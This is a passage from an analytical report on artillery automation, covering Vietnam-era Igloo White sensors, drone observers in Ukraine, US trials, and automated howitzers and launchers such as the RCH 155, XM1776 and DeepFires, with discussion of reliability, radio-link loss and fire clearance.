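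The system needed many people even though its sensors were unattended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the centre's staff at about 400. The first relay aircraft carried crews of 17 or 18 and circled in eight-hour shifts around the clock. The Air Force later replaced them with a small single-engined aircraft that could fly without a pilot, but a pilot was aboard on every operational flight. The sensors' batteries ran down after a few weeks, and other crews then had to drop more sensors.

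The sensors were fairly good detectors. The Air Force dropped more than 20,000 of them in Laos, and 80 percent still worked after the drop, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. But a working sensor was useful only if it landed near a route that the enemy used. In early 1968 the US Marines borrowed sensors to defend their besieged base at Khe Sanh, in South Vietnam, and found them very effective for tracking the enemy. The defenders only had to watch the approaches to one base. They presumably also knew where their own patrols were, so most of the movement they detected was likely to be hostile.

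Along the trail it was harder to tell what had set off a sensor. Wind, thunder, rain and animals (including frogs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine) all caused false alarms. The North Vietnamese deliberately caused more by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors that reacted to sweat and urine. According to Nalty (2005) in *The War against Trucks*, an official US Air Force history, American commanders considered using sensors to police a ceasefire in 1972, but General Lucius Clay of the Pacific Air Forces objected because he did not believe the sensors could separate "friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic". During the bombing campaign, the Air Force had been able to treat nearly all traffic on the trail as hostile. That assumption would not hold under a ceasefire, and it usually doesn't hold for artillery officers working near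 towns.

The sensors also covered only the roads that the Americans already knew about. The road network may eventually have included 12,000 miles (19,000 kilometres) of roads and trails, and every dry season revealed sections that nobody had suspected. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come all the way down the trail undetected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic before the attack, but conceded that counting convoys had not revealed that the enemy was planning a full-scale invasion rather than the usual infiltration. An analyst at the Pacific Air Forces headquarters attributed the failure to a false assumption that the sensors covered the road network adequately. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves a fault in the electronics.

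The results are still in dispute. The Seventh Air Force, which controlled the air strikes, claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a Senate subcommittee pointed out in 1971 that the latest total was greater than the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. They said that most officials discounted the claims by about 30 percent, which would reduce the 1970–71 total to about 14,000. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent, which would reduce it to 5,000.

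Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, has partly defended the claims. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force said it had destroyed in Laos, and concluded that the claims were at least a reasonable starting point. Nalty explains the imports differently. Truck orders rose sharply in 1971, but 80 percent of the vehicles from the Soviet Union arrived at least six weeks before the invasion of March 1972, which suggests that North Vietnam was stocking up for an offensive more than replacing losses. Its total imports almost tripled in the same year, too large a rise for losses on the trail to explain. Nalty's explanation seems better, and it removes much of the support that the import figures gave the claims.

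Even if the published truck counts were accurate, they would not show how much the ground sensors contributed, because they don't separate trucks found by sensors from those that aircrews found themselves. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective weapon on the trail, found most of its own targets. It was a large aircraft with guns, low-light television, infrared sensors and a crew to interpret the pictures. Other aircraft bombed at night using signals from ground sensors, and Major General Alton Slay, who was in charge of operations at the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove these strikes had destroyed a single truck.

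The gunship was the part of Igloo White most like today's observation drone, since both put a movable camera over the target with people operating it. Its crews had problems that drone teams would recognise. Night-vision equipment could not see through foliage, and even twilight blinded the infrared sensors. Infrared cameras have improved greatly since then, but leaves still hide trucks from them. Antiaircraft missiles eventually drove the gunships away from the busiest parts of the trail.

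The Air Force also tried to use ground sensors against artillery. In 1972, North Vietnamese guns were battering the defences of Quang Tri province, and American commanders were desperate to find them. Between June and September, jets planted more than 700 sensors at a cost of about $5.2 million, although the Air Force's own development command had warned that nobody had tested the idea amid the noise of a real battle. Nalty records 204 air strikes and claims of seven guns destroyed or damaged, but no verified loss that could be traced to the sensors. The system was meant to locate guns without observers, but its reports also led to 267 requests for visual reconnaissance.

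A similar attempt to locate missile batteries by sound had been accurate to within twelve yards in tests in Florida, where the testers knew the positions of their sensors and were not under fire. In Laos, pilots dropping sensors from fast jets under fire could not place them exactly where the analysts needed them. One visiting officer reported that a strike launched within minutes of a detection destroyed a sensor.

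Igloo White's surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, and running the system cost about $200 million a year. Nalty concludes that the bombing campaigns it guided did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He blames the jungle, the resilience of the North Vietnamese and poor knowledge of the trail as well as the technology, and he thinks similar sensors might do well in open desert. Bombing the trail may also have saved lives compared with bombing North Vietnam itself, since fewer aircraft were lost over the trail. The sensors could detect the enemy but did little else of a forward observer's job.

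### Ninety seconds in Zaporizhzhia

A drone team can see the target, the shell landing and at least some of the damage, which is a much better view than the analysts in Thailand had. In 2023, Hoffman watched two Ukrainian soldiers do work in ninety seconds that the US Army spreads across a whole fire support team. One flew the drone and the other did everything else. They had little more than a folding table, a cracked tablet and a power bank.

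Hoffman explains that the Army divided the work because no one soldier had all the information. The observer saw the target, the fire support officer knew the infantry's plan, and the airspace staff tracked the aircraft, so a request had to pass from one to the next. That took minutes, but the delay was usually acceptable because a target spotted from a hilltop tended to stay put. In Ukraine, where both armies keep drones overhead all the time, a vehicle that halts in plain view may leave or be hit within a few minutes. The Ukrainians improvised a solution by giving the information to one soldier, the navigator.

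He concludes that "nothing has disappeared from the fire mission", and his description supports this, since the drone did none of the observer's tasks by itself. One man was doing most of a fire support team's work, and he needed to know most of what its members know. Armies that count only the people at the table might miss this and conclude that drones have made most of the team unnecessary.

Some of the checks may also have become less thorough. Hoffman writes that the navigator knew where his drone was because he was looking through it. That accounts for one aircraft, but not for a neighbouring unit's drone or a helicopter crossing the shell's path. The tablet showed friendly troops at their last reported positions, so a patrol that had moved without reporting it would appear in the wrong place. Hoffman doesn't mention civilians, who would have appeared on the navigator's screens only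 if the drone happened to be pointing at them.

Another benefit of the old arrangement, easily mistaken for delay, was that people with different information had to agree before the guns fired. An officer who knew the infantry's plan could stop an observer who had mistaken a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. The navigator had nobody to check him this way. If he misread the drone's picture, his own later checks would probably start from the same mistake. Hoffman himself cites a warning in the American joint manual on fire support that no single system or safeguard, including a digital tracker of friendly positions, should be the only means of clearing fires.

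The Ukrainian team's choice may still be reasonable, because a slow, careful check is of little use if the target has gone or the enemy's drones find the team first.

### What American training and trials have tested

American units have started to train this way. In November 2024 the Pennsylvania National Guard described an exercise in which instructors flew small quadcopters over a training area and sent target information to soldiers on an artillery course, who fired on the targets with three kinds of howitzer. A drone also showed where the shells fell, so the soldiers could correct their fire and assess the damage. Rhen (2024), in *166th Regiment*, quotes an instructor whose main argument for the method is that observers can stay under cover while the drone is exposed instead.

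This was live artillery fire, and it covered every stage from finding the target to assessing the damage. The unit's fire direction officer noted that drones changed only the observer's work, not that of the fire direction centre or the gun crews. He also suggested a more modest use than replacing the observer's own view. An observer who has found a target but has to move could launch a drone to keep watching it.

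Rhen gives no times, no count of corrections and no comparison with observers using binoculars. An instructor flew the drone, so the exercise did not test whether one student could fly, watch, talk and check at once. The article does not mention jamming, decoys or civilians. The instructors were developing procedures and getting soldiers used to the equipment, which is sensible for a school but doesn't show how well the method works.

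A US Army trial at Fort Sill in February and March 2026 focused on the software linking drones to guns. Artillery officers and fire support specialists flew Skydio X10D drones and used OpenAthena, a program from Theta Informatics, to locate and label objects on a range. OpenAthena then sent the information to AFATDS, the Army's existing artillery software. The drones carried only passive cameras, which receive light without emitting a beam, but the trial's network still depended on radios, which transmit.

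Wylie (2026) reported the trial in May in *Soldiers Validate OpenAthena Software & Drones for Enhanced Field Artillery*, an article on a trade site that promotes suppliers' products. The simulated requests for fire showed that the drone, the software and AFATDS could exchange data, and the soldiers used the trial to work out techniques and suggest improvements. But "validate" is too strong, because Wylie gives no figures for target location error, wrong identifications or time, and does not discuss performance under jamming. Wylie also says that observers are much safer when they can stand further back. That is plausible, but a trial with no enemy could not measure it, and in a real war the enemy also hunts for drone teams.

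Whetston (2026) explains in *CDF 26 Furthers Army Fires Transformation* that the trial was part of a larger experiment, which used some technologies live and others only in simulation. The Army also collected regular feedback from the soldiers. The U.S. Army's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires* describes another part of the experiment, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where small drones launched from aircraft acted as forward sensors. They were meant to enter a simulated contested area, locate and positively identify important targets, and send the data to Fort Sill in Oklahoma. Sending real sensor data between two states is a fair test of the network, but the exercise is a weaker test of identification because an army that lays out its own targets controls how hard they are to identify.

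At Fort Sill in 2026, as in Florida in the early 1970s, the equipment worked for people who controlled the conditions. A stronger trial would give the same targets to observers with drones and observers without them, mix in decoys, civilian vehicles and a friendly patrol that has failed to report its position, and count the mistakes.

### The case for an "unmanned fires observer"

Hoffman argues that the equipment has advanced quickly but the Army has not decided who should use it to direct artillery. The short passage in its manual that lets observers work through a drone only compares the process to using a manned aircraft. It creates no qualification and doesn't explain how a mission that starts with a drone gets approved. The Army's main fire support manual, revised in 2024, also omits armed drones from its list of weapons that deliver lethal fires, though it mentions them elsewhere.

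In March 2026 the U.S. Army announced a general rewrite of its doctrine to take account of drones. The announcement, *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026), covers how small units should use drones and defend against them, but, as Hoffman complains, it never mentions fire support. The Army's answer to the broader complaint is that it is deliberately giving soldiers the equipment first and writing the doctrine as they gain experience, because until then it can't know what the doctrine should say. Rules written for the drones of 2017 would indeed have needed rewriting by now.

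Hoffman replies that the risk already exists, because commanders can now rely on a soldier watching a drone feed but have no standard for judging whether that soldier knows enough. He wants the Army to call this job the "unmanned fires observer" and set out what somebody must learn to start a fire mission from drone video and carry it through approval. The job would go to someone like the Ukrainian navigator, not to the pilot, who sees only the camera's view. He would also add the qualification to the joint manual so that the other services recognise it.

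The joint fires observer qualification is a precedent for qualifying drone observers. The services agreed on it about twenty years ago, when the US Air Force could not supply enough terminal attack controllers, the specialists who direct strike aircraft, in Iraq and Afghanistan. Joint fires observers have no authority to approve a strike, but their training lets a commander trust their reports without sending somebody else to look at the target. Hoffman, who trained for the qualification himself, thinks a qualified drone observer could earn the same trust.

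Hoffman's remaining proposal is a shared display of drones, helicopters and artillery trajectories in the lowest 500 feet (about 150 metres) of airspace, which small drones have filled. Brigade and division staffs keep aircraft and shells apart by assigning heights and times, a method that suits a sky with few aircraft. The display would help with the navigator's weakest check, but it would not replace the existing staffs, because a shell spends most of a long flight far above 500 feet, where other aircraft fly. The coordination is worth improving in any case. A former member of a Ukrainian drone team has written that arranging a strike could take more than half an hour, much of it spent coordinating with other friendly teams.

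The U.S. Army already provides some of this training in a drone course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, where artillery instructors use a simulator to teach students to adjust fire from drone video. But adjusting fire is the part of the observer's job that a drone makes easiest. Hoffman's proposed observer would also have to know the infantry's plan, watch the airspace and recognise when the map of friendly positions is out of date. Those skills take longer to teach than interpreting drone video.

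An obvious objection to the new job is that it pushes decisions about strikes too far down the chain of command. Hoffman replies that naming the job would not shift any authority, since commanders can already delegate approval and would remain free not to. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A qualification can show that a soldier knows how to make each check, but not that the soldier can make them all at once, in ninety seconds, while the enemy is looking for the team. Hoffman's evidence that a soldier can do this is one successful mission. Before commanders rely on a single observer, the Army could run the same mission many times in exercises, leave a friendly patrol off the map, and record how often the observer still requests fire.

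## Guns and launchers with no crew at the weapon

The heaviest work, which is loading, pointing and firing the gun, comes after the fire direction centre has sent its settings. When the 4th Infantry Division first used the US Army's newest artillery software on a howitzer in 2025, soldiers did all of this work by hand. Other guns already do most of it automatically, and in July 2026 the Army tested a rocket launcher with nobody aboard.

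### What a gun crew does

A gun crew handles ammunition, prepares the propellant charge, loads, aims, fires and moves the gun. Most of this is physical labour. A 155 mm shell, the usual size for heavy guns in NATO armies, weighs more than 40 kilograms. The American requirement for the towed gun that became the M777, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, allowed up to five soldiers two to three minutes to get the gun ready once its truck had stopped. They then had to fire at least two rounds a minute for as long as the ammunition lasted.

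An automatic loader does the lifting and loading, moving shells and charges from a magazine inside the vehicle to the barrel. On newer guns it also sets the fuze, the device that sets off the explosive in the shell. Motors turn and raise the barrel to the ordered angles, so nobody has to read a number and turn a crank to match it. An electrical command then fires the gun.

An unmanned turret has nobody beside the gun, so it needs an automatic loader, but a gun with an automatic loader can still have a crew inside. On the original South Korean K9, machinery helps load the shells while soldiers load the propellant, according to the Vietnamese news report *Pháo tự hành K9A2 Hàn Quốc khai hỏa cực gắt* (VietNamNet, 2026). The newer K9A2 loads both automatically but still carries three soldiers.

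Even when a gun loads itself, people still drive, maintain the machinery, guard the position and fill the magazine. The RCH 155, a German gun with an unmanned turret, carries 30 shells, so a full refill means moving more than 1.2 tonnes. At the advertised rate of eight rounds a minute, the gun would fire them all in less than four minutes.

Hanwha, which makes the K9, also sells the K10, an armoured vehicle that resupplies it with ammunition. Yang's *K-9 Self-Propelled Howitzer to Undergo Performance Upgrade Once More* says the K10 carries 104 shells and transfers ten a minute. A full load can fill the K9's 48-round magazine twice before someone has to reload the K10.

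### Why one jam can stop the gun

The loader fetches a shell of the right type, sets its fuze, pushes it firmly into the barrel and adds the propellant. The breech, the heavy block that seals the rear of the barrel, then closes. The gun fires and recoils, the breech opens, and the cycle starts again.

Closing the breech on a shell that is only halfway in could wreck the gun, so sensors have to confirm each step of the loading cycle before the next begins. The cycle stops if a shell sticks or if a dirty sensor wrongly indicates that one has.

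Small failure rates add up quickly when a loader must complete several steps for each shell. In a hypothetical loader with six steps, each failing once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that one complete cycle works is 0.999⁶, or 99.4 percent. Emptying a 30-shell magazine takes 180 steps, and the chance that they all work is 0.999¹⁸⁰, or about 84 percent, so roughly one magazine in six would jam before it was empty.

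A crew loading by hand makes mistakes, but it can usually try again or do the step another way. If one soldier is hurt, another can take over. If a part jams in an unmanned turret, the crew has to leave the cab to reach it, and some faults need a workshop. Designers can provide a way to load by hand in an emergency, but two people will struggle to do work that used to take four or five.

### The wrong charge at Fort Sill

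The amount of propellant largely determines how far a shell flies. Crews traditionally made up each charge by hand from bags of propellant. Automatic loaders work better with modular charges, which are rigid blocks that a machine can stack. EDR Magazine's *ADEX 2025* (2025) notes that the K9A2's loader requires them. The RCH 155 carries 144 blocks for its 30 shells, an average of 4.8 per shell, so if it fired only at long range, it might run out of propellant before shells.

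In 1989, a shell fired with too much propellant killed four soldiers at Fort Sill. The accident is a good test of what automatic charge selection could prevent. The shell landed about 10 metres from some 50 to 70 soldiers lining up for dinner. According to survivors cited by Crawley, their instructors had spent the afternoon shouting "Incoming!" as an exercise, and somebody shouted it again just before the shell hit.

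Crawley's article, an account of a survivors' reunion, does not establish how the wrong charge got into the gun. If the fire direction centre ordered the correct charge and somebody at the gun loaded too much, an automatic loader might have saved those lives. It would have counted out the ordered number of blocks, and the software could have prevented the gun from firing if the count was wrong. If the order itself was wrong, the loader would have carried it out exactly, and no soldier would have handled the propellant and had a chance to notice the excess.

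Automation also moves part of the risk of loading the wrong charge to whoever fills the magazine. An automatic loader that counts blocks correctly but can't identify their type can still load the wrong charge if someone has put the wrong type in the magazine.

### The RCH 155

The RCH 155 (Remote Controlled Howitzer) carries its gun in an unmanned turret on the back of a Boxer, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. Its crew is a driver and a commander, who sit in a cab at the front, according to *RCH 155* (2024, since updated) on the Ukrainian specialist blog Artillery and Antitanks.

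KNDS Deutschland, the German arm of a Franco-German arms company, developed the turret from the Panzerhaubitze 2000 (PzH 2000), a tracked howitzer that normally has a crew of five. According to the blog, the older gun was too large and heavy for most military transport aircraft, especially the European A400M. On this account, KNDS first set out to make the gun easier to transport, not to save soldiers.

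A turret with no crew can have thinner armour. According to the blog, the hull resists heavy machine-gun fire, while the turret's light aluminium armour stops only rifle bullets and shell splinters. The two people in the cab are better protected, but the gun and its loading mechanism are easier to disable.

Britain has ordered 72 RCH 155 howitzers. Fiorenza (2026), in *OCCAR orders 72 RCH 155 SPHs for British Army*, reports that OCCAR, a European body that buys weapons for several governments, signed the contract on Britain's behalf on 30 April 2026. The Ministry of Defence valued it at nearly £1 billion, including initial training and support, or a little under £14 million per gun. Shephard's *Is the RCH 155 self-propelled wheeled howitzer for the British Army finally*, published shortly before the signing, gave expected delivery dates of 2029 to 2032. Centrum.cz's *Německo dodalo Ukrajině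 první samohybnou houfnici RCH 155*, a later Czech report, gives 2028 as the start of deliveries.

The performance figures come from the manufacturer, and journalists have not always copied them carefully. Forces News' *Deal with Germany sees British Army move closer to getting new RCH 155 howitzer* reports that the gun can fire up to eight rounds a minute while driving at up to 100 km/h. 24 Kanal's *Давно обіцяні самохідки RCH 155 нарешті працюють на фронті*, a Ukrainian report, gives the limit for firing on the move as 30 km/h on suitable ground. Other reports give 100 km/h as the vehicle's top road speed, so Forces News probably combined two separate figures. Even firing at 30 km/h is unusual, because most howitzers have to stop before they fire.

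### What the RCH 155 has done in Ukraine

Germany has paid €890 million for 54 RCH 155s for Ukraine, and made its first commitment in September 2022. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, handed over the first gun in January 2025, but it stayed in Germany for training. 24 Kanal attributes the long delay to complicated production, testing, design changes and connecting the gun to Ukraine's command software. According to Centrum.cz, the manufacturer was still fixing technical faults in August 2025, after Ukrainian soldiers had tried the gun.

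KNDS was already citing the war in Ukraine to promote the RCH 155 before Britain signed. A spokesperson told Shephard that the gun was being "proven through operations in Ukraine" but could not discuss any lessons. In July 2026 Nicholas Drummond, an adviser to KNDS, announced that the gun had passed its test in combat. The Polish GeekWeek report *RCH 155, nowa artyleria z Niemiec, już jest "sprawdzona w boju"* pointed out that this could mean a few isolated shots or a long period of service.

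Pistorius said in August that Ukrainians thought highly of the RCH-155. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пісторіус підтвердив передачу Україні новітніх гаубиць RCH-155* reported his remark and added that it was still unclear whether the gun had fired in battle. 24 Kanal wrote that crews were hitting targets 40 kilometres away with the first shot and that nobody had complained about the gun. But it took the story from another website and gave no number of shots, so readers can't tell whether such hits are routine or exceptional.

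Better evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Ukraine's 27th Artillery Brigade included the RCH 155 in a video for the country's artillery holiday. Artillery and Antitanks calls this the first confirmation that a combat unit has the gun. The video shows RCH 155s in a shelter and at an open firing position, with metal cages around the turrets to stop drones. UNIAN's *Україна вперше показала німецькі САУ RCH 155, адаптовані до сучасної війни* quotes analysts who say that firing and quickly driving away is no longer enough. If they are right, a good hiding place may be more useful to Ukrainian crews than the ability to fire on the move, the feature that KNDS's customers praise most.

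A holiday video can show that the brigade has the guns and has adapted them. It doesn't show how many rounds a turret fires between breakdowns, which is the information an army buying 72 turrets would most want.

### Archer, the K9 family and the XM1776

The British Army uses 14 Archers, Swedish guns that it bought as a stopgap after giving its older howitzers to Ukraine. The Archer has an automated gun on a six-wheeled articulated off-road truck, with a protected space for the crew. British soldiers could therefore already load and fire a gun from under cover before Britain ordered the RCH 155. According to Forces News, the RCH 155's advantages over the Archer include a smaller crew of two and a fully rotating turret, which should let it fire in any direction without turning the vehicle.

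South Korea is reducing its gun crews in stages. A Hanwha spokesperson told Janes, a specialist defence publisher, that the K9A2's automatic turret cuts the crew from five to three and raises the maximum rate of fire from six rounds a minute to nine. According to EDR Magazine, the gun can sustain that rate for only three minutes.

The spokesperson also said that the K9A2's research and development had ended in August 2021. Five years later it had still not reached the army, so much work evidently remained after the loader had worked on a test range. Kim (2026), in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, expected it to arrive before the end of 2026, while VietNamNet reported that development would end in 2027.

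The US Army's XM1776, which Hanwha and the Army named on 13 October 2026, has a similar automatic turret on an eight-wheeled truck. *Hanwha’s wheeled K9MH 155/52 howitzer selected by the US Army* (Molinelli, 2026) describes a crew of three, "potentially even just 2", who sit in the truck's cab. The gun carries 40 shells and 192 propellant charges, again 4.8 per shell.

The U.S. Army wants the XM1776, a version of the K9 howitzer, to replace the M777, but has not yet decided whether to field it. The U.S. Army's *Army selects Mobile Tactical Cannon prototype system to advance Fires modernization* (2026) describes an agreement for six prototypes with an option for 12 more. The Korea Times' *Hanwha, US Army name US version of K9 howitzer XM1776* (2026) later reported an order for nine with an option for nine more, also 18 in total. Soldiers will test the prototypes for reliability in what the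 Army calls realistic combat conditions. Military Times' *US Army gets first mobile cannon to replace M777 howitzer, officials say* (2026) reports that the first prototype has arrived and that Army leaders hope to have the gun in service by 2031.

| Gun | What machines load | Crew | Where the crew is when the gun fires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PzH 2000 | Shells | 5 | Inside the vehicle, mostly in the turret | In service and at war in Ukraine |
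| K9A1 | Shells, with some manual work | 5 | Inside the vehicle | In service |
| K9A2 | Shells and charges | 3 | Inside the vehicle, or outside it at a fixed position | Close to service |
| RCH 155 | Shells and charges | 2 | Cab | With a Ukrainian combat unit; Britain has ordered 72 |
| XM1776 | Shells and charges | 3, perhaps 2 | Cab | Prototypes |

The crew sizes in the table include only the people needed to work the gun on one mission, not those who refill, repair or guard it, or who take over when the crew sleeps.

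### Three American howitzers that never entered service

The United States tried to build highly automated howitzers long before it turned to South Korea. Its program for the Crusader, a large tracked gun, ended in 2002, "ostensibly" because of growing cost (Trevithick 2026, *South Korea’s Highly Mobile 155mm Artillery System Wins U.S. Army Howitzer Contract*).

The Non-Line-of-Sight Cannon (NLOS-C), another automatically loaded gun, came next. Portal Obronny's *Południowokoreańskie haubice K9 dla amerykańskiej armii. Pierwszy prototyp już w USA* (2026) lists it with the Crusader among the Army's cancelled projects. The NLOS-C was part of Future Combat Systems, a family of new vehicles that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, so the gun could have been cancelled even if its loader worked perfectly.

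Extended Range Cannon Artillery (ERCA) is the most relevant of the three because its loader caused trouble. ERCA put a barrel about 9 metres long on the chassis of the Army's M109 howitzer to reach targets 70 kilometres away. The Army also wanted an automatic loader to raise its rate of fire. Janes reported that the Army was scaling the loader down and would miss its goal of having the improved weapon ready by 2024. Five companies received contracts to look for other ways of firing faster.

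The barrel harmed the program more than the loader did. Molinelli names excessive barrel wear as a particular problem in the trials, and Trevithick cites the Army's explanation that the barrel's length caused technical difficulties. The Army cancelled ERCA in 2024. It then sent a team to Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Israel to look at guns that already worked, according to Defense News' *Leonardo DRS, KNDS team up on Caesar bid for Army cannon* (2025).

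Cost ended one of these three programs, the collapse of a larger project ended another, and an overambitious barrel was a major reason the third ended, so the cancellations don't show that automatic loading doesn't work. They do suggest that it's a bad idea to develop a new loader alongside a new barrel or a new family of vehicles, since a delay in one part holds up all the others. With the XM1776, the Army is buying a loader that another country has spent a decade developing.

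### How automated guns hold up in war

The best wartime evidence comes from the PzH 2000, the howitzer from which the RCH 155 derives, which has been in combat use in Ukraine since the summer of 2022. It is only partly automated, because soldiers in the turret still load the propellant. About a month after the first seven arrived, some displayed error messages and needed repairs. The German armed forces blamed the high rate of fire, which heavily strains the loading mechanism.

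Defense Magazine's *Ukraine Army's PzH 2000 need spare parts* (2024) puts the gun's planned rate at about 100 rounds a day and reports that Ukrainian crews fired far more. If each of the invented loader's six steps failed once in 1,000 attempts, a gun firing 100 rounds a day would stop about three times in five days. At 300 rounds a day, it would stop almost twice a day, even without counting wear from the extra firing.

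The problems persisted in January 2025, when the deputy military attaché at the German embassy in Kyiv lectured about 200 young German officers. Der Spiegel later obtained a transcript. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian troops reportedly face issues with some German weapons*, he called the PzH 2000's performance "outstanding" but thought the gun so technically sensitive that he questioned its suitability for war. Forces News' *The right tanks in the wrong war* mentions frequent barrel overheating and electronic failures.

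Overheating is weak evidence about automation, since any barrel overheats if fired too fast. The electronic failures matter more for the RCH 155, which relies more on electronics.

Ukrainian gunners may still prefer the complicated gun. One of them, Bohdan Nahaj, called the PzH 2000s the best and most precise in an interview for *Sending EU arms back for repairs stalls Ukraine war effort* (Theise, 2025). The same article reports that damaged Western weapons often spend months away from the front because they have to go abroad for repair. Nahaj and the attaché may both be right, since a gun can be excellent when it works, but a commander has to plan around the number of guns that are working.

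None of these accounts compares automated and hand-loaded guns under the same conditions. That would require counting stoppages per 1,000 rounds for each type and recording how long each repair took and how many people it needed. The Army could collect these figures during the XM1776's trials by having M777 crews fire beside it.

### The argument from manpower

Some armies, most clearly South Korea's, want these guns because they are running out of recruits. South Korea's population is ageing, and its armed forces plan to make up for the shortage of soldiers mainly with technology, according to *Südkoreas Armee*, an article in the magazine of the Reservistenverband, the German reservists' association.

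Six K9A1s need 30 crew members, six K9A2s need 18, and six RCH 155s need 12. An army with several hundred guns could cut more than a thousand crew positions.

But these guns need more people than the crews inside them. By March 2026 more than 600 Ukrainians had trained on the RCH 155, for an eventual total of 54 guns. At two seats per gun, that is more than five times as many people as the 108 seats. Some of them learned maintenance, and others are presumably relief crews or replacements for casualties. The ratio will differ in other armies, but multiplying the number of guns by two will underestimate a battery's manpower.

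The remaining jobs may also be harder to fill. An army can train a healthy recruit to carry shells in a few weeks, but a technician who can find an electronic fault in a loader takes much longer to train and can earn good money elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how often the loaders break down, and there is no figure yet from the war for a fully automatic gun.

An army that needs fewer soldiers per weapon can manage with a smaller force, as South Korea may have to, or give the same number of soldiers more weapons. The US Army prefers the second option for its new launchers. Major Abner Gonzalez, an officer in the battalion that tried them out in 2026, said they would give a battalion much more firepower "with the same number of Soldiers".

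### Moving the crew out of the vehicle

A crew in the cab of an RCH 155 is still only a few metres from the gun. Hanwha has designed the K9A2 so that its crew can park it, leave, and fire it from a command post through a cable or a radio link. VietNamNet reports that the company currently intends this mainly for fixed positions. A later version, the K9A3, is supposed to need no crew on board even while moving. A Hanwha official told Janes (2024) that a soldier would drive and fire it remotely and that one control vehicle could handle three guns. Kim expects it in the mid-2030s.

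Rocket launchers can operate without a crew on board sooner than guns can because their crews have less to do. Rockets come in sealed pods with the propellant already inside, so nobody has to select a charge or push a shell into a barrel. The launcher has to drive, point the pod, fire, and exchange the empty pod for a full one.

The US Army tested such a launcher, DeepFires, at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. DVIDS, the American military's media service, published the Army's account. A small crew in a command vehicle directed two robotic vehicles, the launcher and an ammunition carrier. The Army plans to let one command vehicle control up to four launchers and several resupply vehicles. Staff Sergeant Baylee Hopper, who leads a launcher section, said the system "removes our role from the equipment physically altogether".

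DeepFires, which the Army calls an autonomous launcher, is autonomous only in its driving. Its two robotic vehicles follow the crewed one without drivers. According to the Army, soldiers in the command vehicle still make the tactical decisions, so they operate the weapon remotely. Under Lundgren and Wood's definition, a launcher is an autonomous weapon if it selects its own targets, whether or not it drives itself. A self-driving launcher that fired only on a soldier's command would therefore not qualify, because people would still select the target.

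DVIDS's account is public relations, and it doesn't give the number of missions, breakdowns or interventions by the crew. One launcher is also an easy test of a system meant for four, because the crew can watch it constantly. A soldier operating four may have to deal with a stuck vehicle, an empty pod and a new fire mission at the same moment. Gonzalez himself said that a section chief could "theoretically" operate several launchers, and the evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

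### When the radio link fails

This arrangement depends on the link between the command vehicle and its launchers. The enemy can jam the link, a hill can block it, and an antenna can break. In its account, the Army describes a layered communications network meant to keep data flowing under jamming, but does not explain what the launcher does if the network fails.

Designers have to decide separately what an uncrewed launcher should do if it loses its link while driving and while firing. On the road, it can stop, continue to a preset point, or return to where it last had a signal. Each option has risks. Stopping may block a road or leave the launcher in the open, while continuing leaves a heavy vehicle full of rockets moving with nobody able to correct it.

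The safest rule for firing is that a launcher must have a working link. The enemy can then stop it from firing by jamming the link, which is a serious military weakness but doesn't kill the wrong people.

The loss of the radio link is difficult to handle when a commander has just approved a mission. If the launcher fires, it carries out a human decision, but nobody can cancel the mission if a friendly patrol or a bus appears near the target before launch. If it waits, the target may escape. A possible compromise is a time limit on the approval. A short limit would make it less likely that the situation has changed since the commander decided. After launch, the link no longer matters for an ordinary rocket, because nobody can call it back.

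A slow link may cause more trouble than a dead one. The operator knows something is wrong when the picture freezes, but if the picture arrives half a minute late, the operator may approve a shot based on a scene that has already changed. The system can guard against this by showing the picture's age and rejecting commands when the picture is too old.

The K9A2's wired option avoids jamming, but the cable limits how far the soldiers can be from the gun, and shell splinters can cut it. If one command vehicle controls four launchers, losing it would stop all four unless a second crew could take them over. And if a rocket pod sticks on a launcher several kilometres away, somebody has to drive out and free it, even though the Army wanted to remove people from that position.

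## Clearance, approval and legal responsibility

Even when a gun can load and fire itself, people still have to check that the shells won't hit friendly troops, aircraft or places where fire is prohibited, and someone with authority has to approve the mission. The law also requires the people who decide to fire to consider what the target is and how many civilians the attack may harm.

### What people check before the guns fire

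In the US Army's traditional sequence, as Hoffman describes it in his Modern War Institute article, the fire support officer checks a request for fire against the infantry's plan and the coordination measures in force. These measures are lines and zones that commanders mark on the map in advance to show where units may fire freely, where they must ask first and where they may not fire.

Some parts of the clearance process only require comparing recorded data, such as checking the target's location against the boundary of a forbidden area. A computer does this faster than a person with a map and won't misread a grid reference, as a tired person might. Other parts depend on unrecorded facts or on weighing considerations that can't be measured on the same scale.

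| Check | What software can compare | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly troops | The target's location with the last reported position of each unit | Whether the reports are recent and complete |
| Aircraft | The shell's path with planned routes and tracked aircraft | Whether a pilot has changed route, or a small drone is flying that nobody has reported |
| Forbidden areas | The target's location with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected places | Whether the list is up to date |
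| Nature of the target | A camera image with stored examples of military vehicles | Whose vehicle it is, what it is doing, whether the people near it are surrendering |
| Harm to civilians | The weapon's expected effects with data on buildings and population | Who is there now, and whether the likely harm is excessive for the military gain |

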